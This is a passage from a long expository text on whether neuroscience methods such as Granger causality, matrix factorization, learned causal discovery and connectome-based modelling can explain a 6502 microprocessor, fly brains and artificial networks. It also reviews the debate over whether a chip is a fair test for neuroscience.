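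Jonas and Kording applied the conditional version to five regions: two parts of the instruction decoder, the status bits (which record, for example, whether the last sum produced a carry), the registers and the accumulator. They used 100 one-millisecond stretches of each game and based each prediction on the past 20 time steps. They report five main findings, which can be compared with the chip's design.

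| Granger result | Chip's design |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | Correct |
| The decoder influences the registers | Correct: its signals control when registers send and receive numbers |
| The registers influence the accumulator | Correct |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate (Donkey Kong) | Wrong: they work independently |
| The accumulator doesn't influence the registers (Pitfall) | Wrong: it does |

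This is better than the results from single transistors. Someone who knew nothing about the chip would get a partly correct sketch of its organisation, but could not tell which of its arrows were correct.

The false link within the decoder probably comes from a shared cause. Both parts respond to the instruction that the chip has just fetched, and the part of the chip that stores it was not among the five regions. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, consider this problem serious enough to rule out causal conclusions from most brain recordings. An unrecorded third signal could have produced any relation we observe between two signals, and no statistical technique can rule this out from the recordings alone. A neuroscientist who records a few hundred neurons leaves out millions that may influence them. Mehler and Kording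 would prefer to call a statistical link found this way an improvement in predictive power.

The missing arrow in Pitfall may be partly correct. The chip has a path from the accumulator to the registers, but a number travels along it only when an instruction in the program copies it. If the game's start-up code rarely did that during the recording, the accumulator had little influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording compared their arrows with what the circuit can do, and a particular run may not use every path.

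Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, defend Granger causality against a similar criticism from other researchers. They argue that it measures a directed statistical dependence between signals, that it was never meant to reveal the physical mechanism, and that it is useful for exploring data when no specific hypothesis is available. On this view, the link within the decoder isn't an error, because the activity of one part may well help to predict the other's. This is a good defence of the statistic, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what would happen if one of the parts were damaged.

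They also give reasons to think the chip analysis could have been better. Filtering a signal, or averaging it over space or time, makes it harder to fit with the usual models, and the chip signals had been filtered and averaged over both space and time. Barnett and colleagues show that fitting the two prediction models separately gives less accurate estimates than deriving both from a single model. The equations of Ding and colleagues use separate models, so better software might have changed some of the arrows.

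However, software can't remove the mismatch between the method and the chip. The standard method assumes that signals are noisy and effects add up linearly, but digital logic is neither noisy nor linear. In the one-bit adder, ignoring the carry, the sum digit is 1 when *A* and *B* differ. If *B* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is the sum digit, whatever the value of *A*. The correlation between *A* and the sum is therefore zero, even though *A* directly affects the sum. A linear model that includes both inputs doesn't detect this effect either.

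The absence of noise can also make the method miss a real cause. When a program repeats a loop exactly, a region's own past may be enough to predict its activity perfectly. Adding the past of its true cause then can't improve the prediction, so the method finds no influence.

### Six components from the whole chip

The last of the four analyses used all 3,510 transistors together. Recordings of this size are too large to inspect by eye, so neuroscientists often reduce them to a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorization. They put the activity of the transistors over 100,000 time steps into a table *X*, with a row for each transistor, and searched for two smaller tables whose product came as close to it as possible:

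$$X \approx WH, \quad \text{minimising } \lVert X - WH \rVert^2$$

With six components, *H* contains six signals that vary over time, and *W* contains six numbers for each transistor, measuring how much of each signal is in its activity. None of the numbers in either table can be negative, so the components can only add to one another. The original table has 351 million entries, and the two smaller ones have about 621,000 in total.

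For Space Invaders, they compared each component with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the clock, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. The opposite phase is a real feature of the design, because the 6502 does different work in each half of the clock cycle. A third component followed the read-write signal, which determines whether the processor reads from or writes to memory.

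Researchers who find a match like this in a brain usually take it as a sign that the brain uses the variable. That inference would be correct here, since the processor does use all of these signals. A person who had never heard of a clock might notice two sets of transistors alternating at a fixed interval and guess that something was keeping time, which would be a more useful discovery than a transistor tuned to brightness.

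However, Jonas and Kording depended on their knowledge of the chip to reach these results. They compared the components with 25 signals whose purposes were known, and a neuroscientist has no such list. They also set the number of components to six by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they showed particularly clear examples from the 150 resulting correlations.

The three matches also leave out almost everything the processor calculates. The clock runs the same way whether the program is adding scores or moving an invader. The method picks out such signals because it is designed to reproduce as much of the table as possible, and a clock affects many transistors at every step. A carry in the adder affects a few transistors for a moment, so leaving it out barely reduces accuracy. Jonas and Kording also list as limitations that they recorded only the start of each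 game, and that their method was linear and could not represent the hierarchy of gates, adders and larger units. They suggest testing whether the results carry over from one chip to another, as findings in neuroscience should carry over from one animal to another.

### Training a network to recognise causes

Standard methods for finding causes rely on general assumptions, such as that effects are linear. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) instead trained a neural network on examples to recognise cause and effect from ordinary recordings. To get the examples, they first used the same simulated chip to find out which transistors affect which.

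They couldn't simply take the true causes from the netlist, because it shows which transistors share a wire but not which way an influence travels. So they obtained them by experiment:

1. They divided each run into stretches of 128 half-clocks, a half-clock being half of a clock cycle. Within each half-clock they recorded 30 smaller steps, to catch the order in which transistors switch.
2. In the middle of a stretch, they perturbed one transistor, forcing it to a chosen value, and recorded all the others for the next half-clock.
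3. They compared this with the same half-clock in an undisturbed run. If a second transistor behaved differently, they counted the first as its cause at that time.
4. They repeated this for every transistor with a distinct recording, in 320 stretches.

The measure of the effect of transistor *i* on transistor *j* is the average size of the difference:

$$\text{effect}_{i \to j} = \text{mean}\,\big|x_j^{\,i\text{ perturbed}} - x_j^{\,\text{undisturbed}}\big|$$

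The simulator is deterministic, so any value above zero must come from the perturbation. Stopping after one half-clock excluded most of the knock-on effects that would spread across the chip. Many transistors had identical recordings, and removing the duplicates usually left 400 to 600.

The network was a transformer, the type also used in language models. It received the undisturbed recordings of two transistors and estimated the probability that the first affected the second. Wang and Kording trained it on pairs from one half of the chip's transistors, using the perturbation results as the correct answers. They then tested it on pairs from the other half, in stretches of Donkey Kong it had not seen, without giving it any perturbation results.

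### How to score a search for rare causes

In the first stretch there were only about 300 true cause-effect pairs among 36,000 possible ones. A program that always answered "no" would be right more than 99% of the time and would find nothing. We need a score that depends on finding the rare pairs without raising too many false alarms. Two quantities capture this:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true pairs found}}{\text{all pairs reported}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{true pairs found}}{\text{all true pairs}}$$

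Suppose a method finds 240 of the 300 true pairs, a recall of 80%, and wrongly reports 5% of the other 35,700. That false-alarm rate seems low, but it produces 1,785 false pairs. Only 240 of the 2,025 reported pairs are true, a precision of 12%, so an experimenter who followed them up would waste about seven attempts out of eight.

A method that gives each pair a probability can report every pair above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve averages the precision over all levels of recall. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about the proportion of true pairs, which is 0.008 in this example.

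Wang and Kording compared the transformer with four standard methods: correlation, Granger causality, mutual information and VAR-LiNGAM. Mutual information detects both linear and non-linear relations. VAR-LiNGAM fits a linear model and uses the shape of the noise to infer direction. The table gives the average area over five stretches of each game.

| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
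|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Learned method | **0.48** | **0.44** | **0.49** |

The standard methods do much better than chance, but most of the pairs they report are wrong. Granger causality can distinguish "*A* affects *B*" from "*B* affects *A*", while correlation gives both the same score. On Donkey Kong this advantage made no difference on average. Wang and Kording had to use the simple two-signal version of Granger causality because methods that take all the other transistors into account were too slow for hundreds of signals, so the comparison doesn't show how well those methods would have done.

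The area under the ROC curve, a more common score, would have made the difference look much smaller. It measures how often a method ranks a true pair above a false one. On Donkey Kong, correlation scored 0.87 and the learned method 0.97. Both scores are high because most of the false pairs are easy to rank low when there are so many of them.

### What the network had learned

A network can do well on a test by using an accidental regularity, so Wang and Kording checked what theirs relied on. The parts of the recordings that most influenced its answers were the moments when the transistors switched. They then shifted one recording by a half-clock, so that the effect came before the cause. The network's confidence about these pairs, which had been high, fell to almost nothing.

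The method therefore seems to rely on one transistor switching just after another, which is a sensible cue in digital logic. In the adder, the value of *A* has no correlation with the sum digit, but whenever *A* switches and *B* stays the same, the sum digit switches too, so the timing reveals an influence that average values don't show. The cue may be specific to this simulator, though, because the 30 steps within a half-clock are stages in the program's calculation of the new voltages, and delays on a physical chip could be different.

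The results for Pitfall and Space Invaders are encouraging because the network had been trained only on Donkey Kong. But all the test stretches came from the first 768 half-clocks of each game, most likely before any of the games had drawn anything. The network was therefore applied to the start-up routines of the other games, which may have a lot in common with Donkey Kong's. The chip also contains many repeated circuits, such as the eight bits of each register, so some transistors in the test half may have had close counterparts in the training half. Neither point explains the network's advantage over the standard methods, but they mean that the results test transfer within one chip rather than to a new one.

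Wang and Kording also trained their method on other kinds of data. On NetSim, a collection of simulated brain scans, it scored between 0.71 and 0.99 on 14 of 17 simulations, while none of the standard methods reached 0.5. On the other three, which differed too much from its training examples, it scored between 0.31 and 0.41, about the same as the standard methods. On simulated gene networks, with only about 270 true pairs in each set of 10,000, it scored 0.04 to 0.06. The amount of training data also mattered on the chip, where training on a single stretch gave a score of only about 0.25.

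The method can succeed despite Mehler and Kording's objection because it learns from examples. An unrecorded signal could still, in principle, produce any pattern that the network treats as causal. The network has learned how often that happens on this chip, and its results are reliable only for pairs that resemble those in its training data.

Wang and Kording acknowledge that neither neuroscience nor medicine has large collections of recordings paired with the results of perturbing the same system. Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*, a review that Kording co-wrote, blame unrealistic datasets and inadequate evaluation scores for the limited practical use of causal discovery methods. Applying a method to a new system also remains a research problem. *Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining*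 (2026) describes existing approaches as typically tuned to one dataset and proposes training on varied data so that a method can handle unfamiliar systems.

If neuroscientists could perturb a representative sample of cells in an animal, they might use this approach to predict the effects of perturbing the rest. That would save many experiments, but they would still need to do the initial ones and repeat them if the next brain area worked differently.

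### Transistor 452

Even perfect knowledge of causes at one moment may not apply at another. When Wang and Kording perturbed transistor 452 at half-clock 960, many other transistors changed. At half-clocks 704 and 832, the same perturbation changed only a few transistors or almost none. Transistor 452 acts on another transistor that connects directly to one of the chip's clock wires. This explains how it can affect so much of the chip, but not why it does so only some of the time.

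The number of true causal pairs on the whole chip also varied, from about 200 in most stretches to more than 400 in roughly every third one. Wang and Kording suspect that this pattern comes from the console's graphics chip, which exchanges signals with the processor and which they didn't record. A loop in the program could have a similar effect. They perturbed the processor once every 128 half-clocks, so successive perturbations would fall at different points in a short loop, and every third one might fall at the same point.

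They describe the underlying causal structure as changing over time, although the wiring stays the same. In a NAND gate, for example, input *A* affects the output only while input *B* is 1. An experimenter who perturbs *A* at two different moments may find an effect at one and not the other, and both results are correct.

A list of causes needs to include the conditions under which each one operates, because the chip's computation depends on those conditions. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs, *A* and *B*, are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 when either input is. A list of causes for each gate would contain the same two entries, "*A* affects the output" and "*B* affects the output". An experimenter can tell the gates apart by setting the inputs to all four combinations and recording the output. Even then, recognising that a group of such gates adds two numbers requires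 knowing that their voltages represent binary digits.

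## From wiring diagram to function

Wang and Kording needed many thousands of perturbations to find out which transistors affect which. A connectome gives less information about each pair of units, mainly whether they connect, but it covers the whole system at once. Three very different kinds of system now have complete connectomes. The 6502's netlist covers 3,510 transistors. The map in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* covers all 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. An artificial network has an exact connectome from the start, because the computer uses its weights to run it.

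None of these maps explains a system's function by itself. Researchers have had to combine them with something else, such as the rule for how each unit responds to its inputs, the task the system performs, or a hypothesis about what some part is for.

### Sorting cells by their partners

Anatomists often begin by sorting neurons into types, on the assumption that cells of one type do the same job. Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, wrote a program that does this from the wiring. It assumes that every cell belongs to one hidden type, and that the probability of a connection between two cells depends only on their types and the distance between them. For cells of types *m* and *n* at distance *d*, the probability is

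$$p = p_{min} + \frac{p_{max} - p_{min}}{1 + e^{(d-\mu_{mn})/\lambda_{mn}}}$$

Here μ is the distance at which the probability is halfway between its upper and lower limits, and λ sets how gradually it falls with distance. If the limits are 1 and 0, μ is 50 micrometres and λ is 10, cells 20 micrometres apart connect 95% of the time and cells 80 micrometres apart connect 5% of the time.

The program infers the number of cell types by trying many ways of dividing up the cells and favouring those that make the observed wiring probable. Two cells can be of the same type if they connect to the same kinds of partner at similar distances, even if they don't connect to each other. Without the distance term, the program mistook small local clusters for separate types, because two cells of the same type at opposite ends of a retina have no neighbours in common.

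For 950 cells from a mouse retina, Jonas and Kording also gave the program the depth of each cell body and of its synapses. Its groups closely matched anatomists' broad classes, although it merged many of the 71 finer types. For the roundworm, the program had only connections and distances. It mostly separated motor neurons, sensory neurons and interneurons, but also produced some mixtures that were hard to explain.

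### Several types of one transistor

They then applied the program to the part of the 6502 that contains the X and Y registers and the S register, which keeps track of a reserved area of memory. The program's input was the position of each transistor and the connections between the transistors' terminals.

One of the resulting groups contained "clocked" transistors, which hold a stored digit. Two others contained transistors with one terminal connected to ground. Most of these serve as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 because a high voltage on the control terminal connects the output to ground. Another group controlled whether the three registers took a number from a shared bus or put one onto it.

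All of these transistors are physically the same type. The groups reflect the jobs that their connections give them, and an engineer would recognise those jobs. This is a better result than a "Donkey Kong transistor", since an inverter does the same job in every program.

But the program produced only unnamed groups. Jonas and Kording needed the chip's schematics to identify one as clocked transistors and another as inverters. They gave accuracy scores for the retina and the worm, but described the chip's match only in words. A transistor's type also doesn't reveal which digit it helps to store. The eight circuits of a register are nearly identical, but one holds the ones digit and another the 128s digit, and arithmetic depends on the difference.

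Clustering has had similar results in flies. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes that a clustering algorithm recovered well-studied circuits from the wiring of a large part of the fly brain, but that it remained unclear what dynamics would make those circuits carry out distinct computations.

### A perfect simulation that explains nothing

The chip's dynamics are easy to add because every transistor is the same predictable switch. A simulator can start from the voltages at one moment, work out which transistors are on and which wires they connect to ground, update the voltages, and repeat until they stop changing. Jonas and Kording (2017) write that their study would have been impossible without the netlist.

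Someone can run this simulation without knowing that the chip can add. It gives the voltage on every wire but not what the voltage represents, and the same circuit can compute different things depending on that. For example, a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if a high voltage means 1. If a low voltage means 1, it is an OR gate, because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The netlist also lacks the program, which is stored in the game cartridge.

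The netlist passes the replacement test, since a copy of the chip worked when engineers plugged it into real Ataris. But it describes the chip only at Marr's lowest level, implementation. Jonas and Kording knew of no algorithm for inferring function from anatomy that went much beyond sorting cells into types.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Neurons don't share a simple, known rule. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), a review centred on the fruit fly, lists what is missing from a map of synapses. The number of synapses between two cells is only a rough guide to the strength of their connection, and the map doesn't directly show whether the connection excites or inhibits. It also leaves out electrical connections between cells and the chemical signals that change how a whole circuit behaves.

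Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, filled these gaps as simply as they could. They modelled 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain and gave all of them the same rule. A neuron's voltage *v* moves with its input *g* and leaks back towards its resting value:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - v_{rest})}{20\ \text{ms}} \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{5\ \text{ms}}$$

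The resting voltage is −52 millivolts. If *v* reaches −45, the neuron fires and resets. Each time a neuron fires, the input *g* of every cell it contacts rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory, so about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting cell fire. The 0.275 was the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues took the other constants from earlier work and used software predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter to decide whether the neuron was excitatory or inhibitory.

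They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

In a larger test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and compared the results with the model's predictions.

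| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 95% of the cell types, but always predicting "no extension" would have been right about 87% of them. The better evidence is that 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, and that it identified 10 of the 14 cell types that extend the proboscis. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without this experiment.

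Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead inhibit feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong sugar signal, and experiments confirmed both points. The model also captured a difference that is not obvious from direct connections alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a cell that triggers grooming, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively, but only the first group activates the cell strongly, both in the model and in living flies. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell, and silencing those three lets the cell fire.

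The model's failures mostly came from its simplifications. A neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, but the model predicts that it inhibits its targets and has no effect on feeding. Phantom may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which would let the cells that drive the proboscis fire. That can't happen in the model because every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no ongoing inhibition to remove.

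Shiu and colleagues also had to know which neurons sense sugar and which move the proboscis. Finding the path between these two groups nearly explains the behaviour, because the fly simply extends its proboscis in response to sugar. A path from the chip's memory to the television screen would explain much less, because it wouldn't show how the numbers change along the way.

### Adding a task

Detecting motion is harder, because a circuit has to compare current visual input with input from a moment earlier. The result depends on how quickly each type of cell responds, which the connectome doesn't show. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) found suitable values for these response speeds by training a model to detect motion, which is presumably what the circuit does.

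Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same circuit for each small patch of the visual field, so they gave all neurons of a type the same response speed and resting voltage, and gave all connections between two types the same strength per synapse. This left 734 numbers to find, compared with more than a million without the wiring diagram. They trained the model on film clips to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A second network computed the estimate from the model's activity at the current moment only, so it could not detect motion by itself.

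They trained 50 versions from different starting points, without using any recordings from flies, and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether a cell responds more strongly to light or dark for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. They also predicted that two families of cells, T4 and T5, respond to motion in particular directions, and that the cells feeding into them do not.

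Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the information to see which parts mattered:

- With the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still predicted preferences for light or dark but did badly on direction. The wiring alone was enough for the simpler property.
- With the task but only the connections between cell types, without the detailed wiring of individual cells, it predicted neural activity poorly.
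- Without the number of synapses in each connection, it could predict which cells respond to a direction of motion, but not which direction they prefer.
- Predicting light and dark preferences required knowing which connections excite and which inhibit.

Even the full wiring and the task together did not always determine how a cell type responds. In real flies, the cell type T4c responds to upward motion. It did the same in some of the 50 versions, but it responded to downward motion in some and had no preferred direction in others. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than half a percent. The mechanism differed between these two groups, with two of the cell types that inhibit T4c swapping their preferences for light and dark. Recording from T4c or either of those two cell types in a fly would show which mechanism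 is correct.

### When the wiring leaves the activity open

A circuit of two cells shows why the same wiring can behave in different ways. Each cell receives a constant input of 1 and inhibits the other with a strength of 1. Their activities settle where

$$r_1 = g \cdot \max(0,\ 1 - r_2) \qquad r_2 = g \cdot \max(0,\ 1 - r_1)$$

A wiring diagram doesn't show the gain *g*, which measures how strongly a cell responds to its input. If *g* is 0.5, both cells settle at ⅓, whatever their initial activity. If *g* is 2, any small difference between them grows until one cell is at 2 and the other at 0. Only the circuit with the higher gain can make a choice and remember it.

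Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in larger circuits. They treated one simulated network, the "teacher", as the brain. They gave a second network, the "student", the same connectome but not the gains and other properties of the teacher's neurons. They trained the student to match recordings from a few of the teacher's neurons, then tested whether it could predict the activity of the others. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from a circuit that moves the larva and the other from the adult's system for tracking its heading.

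A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance, but students without the connectome failed to predict them. The number of recorded neurons needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. In a 2024 talk (abstract on the seminar site World Wide), Beiran said that the connectome and the task together often don't determine a network's activity, and that recordings from a few neurons can remove the ambiguity. Lappalainen and colleagues had the same problem with T4c and solved it the same way.

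Sparse wiring also helps, because every absent connection rules out some possible mechanisms. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They retrained copies that had the original's connections but not their strengths. When the original had 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between its units' activity and the copy's was 0.85. At 80%, it fell to 0.38. Giving the copies rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every level of sparsity.

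These tests somewhat favor the model, since it and the system it imitates consist of the same kind of simple unit. The model may not fit real neurons as well. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) notes that measured signals don't spread through the roundworm's nervous system as predicted from its anatomy.

### From the brain to the legs

Early fly models did not join the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, because the maps of the two came from different animals. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents a unified map that includes the roughly 1,300 neurons carrying signals down from the brain and the 1,800 carrying them up. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* reports an untrained model of the joined system. In this model, a pathway carries a signal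 if it supplies about 2% or more of its target's input. The model's failures came from two things the map lacks, an electrical synapse and ongoing activity. The lack of ongoing activity is also the likely reason Shiu and colleagues' model failed on Phantom.

Kyllmann and Keesey describe a simulation of the fly nerve cord that identified three neurons able to generate the rhythm of walking. It also predicted that DNb08, a neuron nobody had tested, would set off a rhythm through the cells downstream of it. When experimenters activated DNb08 in living flies, the legs moved rhythmically, in a pattern different from walking.

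Another team has connected the nerve cord to a simulated body with 96 leg muscles, according to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news story from that year's Society for Neuroscience meeting. When the team prompted the digital fly to turn, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that in real flies making the same movement. Activating those neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn.

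A model built from a connectome can behave well for reasons other than its wiring. After the male fly's connectome came out, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code and found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one that played a rhythm game said it had learned a single track and couldn't play others. It hardly used its visual input. Running the same program with shuffled wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did with their own model, would show how much the fly's connections contributed. Their contribution also depends on what we measure. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) concludes that, in a fly larva, the number and strength of each neuron's connections largely determine the overall size of the response, while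 the exact wiring determines where signals go.

### Reading a function from the map

A researcher can also look at a map and recognise a circuit. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) applies this approach to six cell types in the fly's visual system. Three of them, the Dm3 types, had looked like randomly scattered fibres until researchers separated them by their connections and found that the fibres of each type run along a different axis of the fly's hexagonal eye. Seung worked out from the wiring which part of the visual field each cell should respond to, and predicted that the cells detect the orientation of edges and help the fly to see shapes. According to Kyllmann and Keesey, recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction for the Dm3 cells.

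Seung needed both the wiring diagram and a concept that neuroscience already had. Hubel and Wiesel had found cells tuned to orientation in cats some sixty years earlier, so he knew what such a circuit might look like. Looking for known circuits in a wiring diagram can lead a researcher to see ones that aren't there, so the later recordings are important. This approach also can't find a kind of circuit that nobody has thought of.

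### Clustering the weights of a network

The makers of an artificial network know its exact wiring, the strength and sign of every connection, the rule each unit follows, and the task they trained it on. Fly researchers had to measure, guess or fit all of these. But the makers don't know how the network divides the task among its units, or whether it divides it at all.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues looked for such divisions in networks that classify images. They treated each network as a graph, with the absolute value of the weight between two units as the strength of their link. They then used a standard algorithm to divide the graph into 16 clusters, or 32 for the largest networks, keeping strongly linked units together as far as possible. Finally, they split each cluster by layer, because units in different layers tend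 to represent different things.

To test a cluster, they lesioned all its units at once and measured how much accuracy the network lost. Losing any large group of units is likely to do some damage, so they also lesioned 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. If the clusters correspond to real divisions of labour, lesioning them should usually do more damage than lesioning random groups.

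They ranked each cluster against its 19 random groups and turned the rank into a number *p* between 0 and 1, with low values for the most damaging lesions. They then combined the *n* clusters of a network into one score:

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

If the clusters were no different from random groups, *F* would be about 0.98. The logarithm gives great weight to a few very damaging lesions. If half the clusters did more damage than all 19 of their random groups and the other half did less than all of theirs, *F* would be about 1.86, even though the clusters' average rank would be the same as that of random groups. Hod and colleagues therefore also compared the average damage, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 1 means that clusters and random groups do equal damage. The table gives their results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network. The last column uses the same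 scale to compare how unevenly a lesion affects the image classes.

| Network and images | *F* (chance: 0.98) | Average damage (equal: 1) | Unevenness across classes (equal: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, small photographs in 10 classes | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
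| VGG-16, photographs in 1,000 classes | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, photographs in 1,000 classes | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

All five networks have more highly important clusters than chance would produce. But in three of the five, the average cluster matters less than a random group. So the weights help find some groups that the network relies on, but a cluster picked without further testing may well be unimportant.

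The last column is below 1 for every network, so lesioning a cluster affected the classes more evenly than lesioning a random group. If the clusters had specialised in recognising particular classes, such as cats or the digit 7, lesioning them should have affected the classes less evenly. Another test gave some evidence of a different kind of specialisation. For each group, Hod and colleagues used optimisation to create an image that excited its units as strongly as possible. A cluster's image often excited its units more strongly than a random group's image excited that group, which suggests that the units in a cluster respond to related patterns. The difference was usually small, averaging about 9% for the weight-based clusters of VGG-16 in the table.

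They also clustered units by how similarly they responded to images, and the results were about as good as those from the weights alone. This is encouraging for connectomics, because the wiring held about as much of this kind of information as recordings did. But their method doesn't identify what a cluster does or how clusters work together, and they recommend it for choosing which groups to study more closely. It also ignores the sign of each weight, so a unit that excites another looks the same as one that suppresses it. In the fly's visual system, Lappalainen and colleagues needed the signs even to predict whether a cell prefers light or dark.

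## Is a microprocessor a fair test?

Unlike an image classifier or a fly's visual system, a microprocessor doesn't consist of units that add up many weighted inputs. Some neuroscientists thought the chip results had little to do with their field. According to Science News, when Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some people said they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. In a public question session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), Jonas said many colleagues accepted the criticism of other methods but thought it was unfair when applied to the method they used themselves.

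How much the objections matter depends on which conclusion we draw from the chip. Suppose a neuroscientist takes a power law in a brain recording as a sign of criticality. The chip's similar power law is enough to show that the pattern alone can't justify the inference, however different chips and brains are. But to predict that the same methods will fail to explain brains, we have to assume that the chip resembles a brain in whatever respects made the methods fail. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, but they also make this prediction, because they see little reason to expect any of their methods to be more meaningful on a brain.

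### Designed, serial and predictable

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A brain can respond differently to the same situation, while computers are supposed to respond the same way every time. Brains also have many redundant circuits that can take over when one fails. Evolution shaped the brain over millions of years for specialised tasks such as spotting an angry face, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Sejnowski concluded that researchers shouldn't expect methods for understanding one to work on the other. In The Economist's *Through a glass, darkly*, the machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux said that the 6502 handles information sequentially, while brains and modern processors carry out many computations at once.

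Jonas and Kording reply that many of the chip's differences from a brain should make it easier to analyse. It has a clearer architecture, far fewer modules, one type of transistor and no randomness, and an experimenter can manipulate any part of it. They ask how methods that fail on a simple processor could work on a brain. Anthony Zador told Science News that the paper expressed something most thoughtful people believed but hadn't said out loud, namely that current methods might never show how the brain computes. The tinnitus researchers Krauss and Schilling (2020), in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, also accepted the test. They concluded that tinnitus research needed computational models that make testable predictions, not just more data.

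Whether a difference between the chip and a brain makes the chip easier to analyze depends on the method. Redundancy hides the effects of lesions, so the chip's lack of it should make lesion studies easier. Jonas said in the question session that plasticity and recovery are the biggest problem for lesion studies in complex animals, and that the microprocessor has no known equivalent. The lesion studies on the chip therefore avoided a major source of error, but their results were still misleading. The chip's predictability also helps lesion studies, but it can make Granger causality miss real causes.

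Damage to a brain can also be more informative than damage to a chip. Benster, writing for NeuWrite West, contrasts the chip, which either crashes or runs, with zebrafish that showed subtle changes in behaviour after a lesion, such as swimming more often. Some of this contrast arises because Jonas and Kording scored the effect of each lesion as all or nothing.

Varoquaux's point about serial processing is harder to answer. The 6502 carries out one instruction at a time, so every program uses the same adder. In a parallel system, one group of cells can be dedicated to detecting edges, and what that group responds to and what fails without it are good clues to its function. When every task uses the same part in turn, those observations mostly reflect the tasks. Jonas conceded the difference to The Economist. In the paper, Jonas and Kording argue that brain modules can also switch their inputs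 and outputs, and that even the primary visual cortex mixes very different cells in one place. Experiments on a chip can't show how far brains reuse their parts.

### The program in memory

Sejnowski also objected that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, while in the brain "the software is the hardware" and changes with learning. Everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the game cartridge, but Jonas and Kording lesioned the processor. A commenter on the web forum MetaFilter suggested lesioning the program's memory instead and treating the processor as background machinery. The commenter wrote that hackers had been doing essentially this since the 1970s, with much better results.

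Suppose a game stores the number of remaining lives in one byte of memory, and one instruction subtracts 1 from it whenever the character dies. If a hacker replaces that instruction with one that does nothing, the player has endless lives and the rest of the game works as before. This lesion removes one function of the game and correctly shows which part of the program was responsible for it. Tuning curves would improve as well, because a byte that stores the character's horizontal position would be tuned to that position, and we would be right to say that the byte represents it.

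On this view, a transistor is more like a part that all neurons use than like a neuron itself. One such part is the ion channel, a pore through which charged particles enter and leave the cell. A poison that blocked one type of ion channel everywhere might abolish one behaviour and spare another, but few people would call that type the channel for the lost behaviour.

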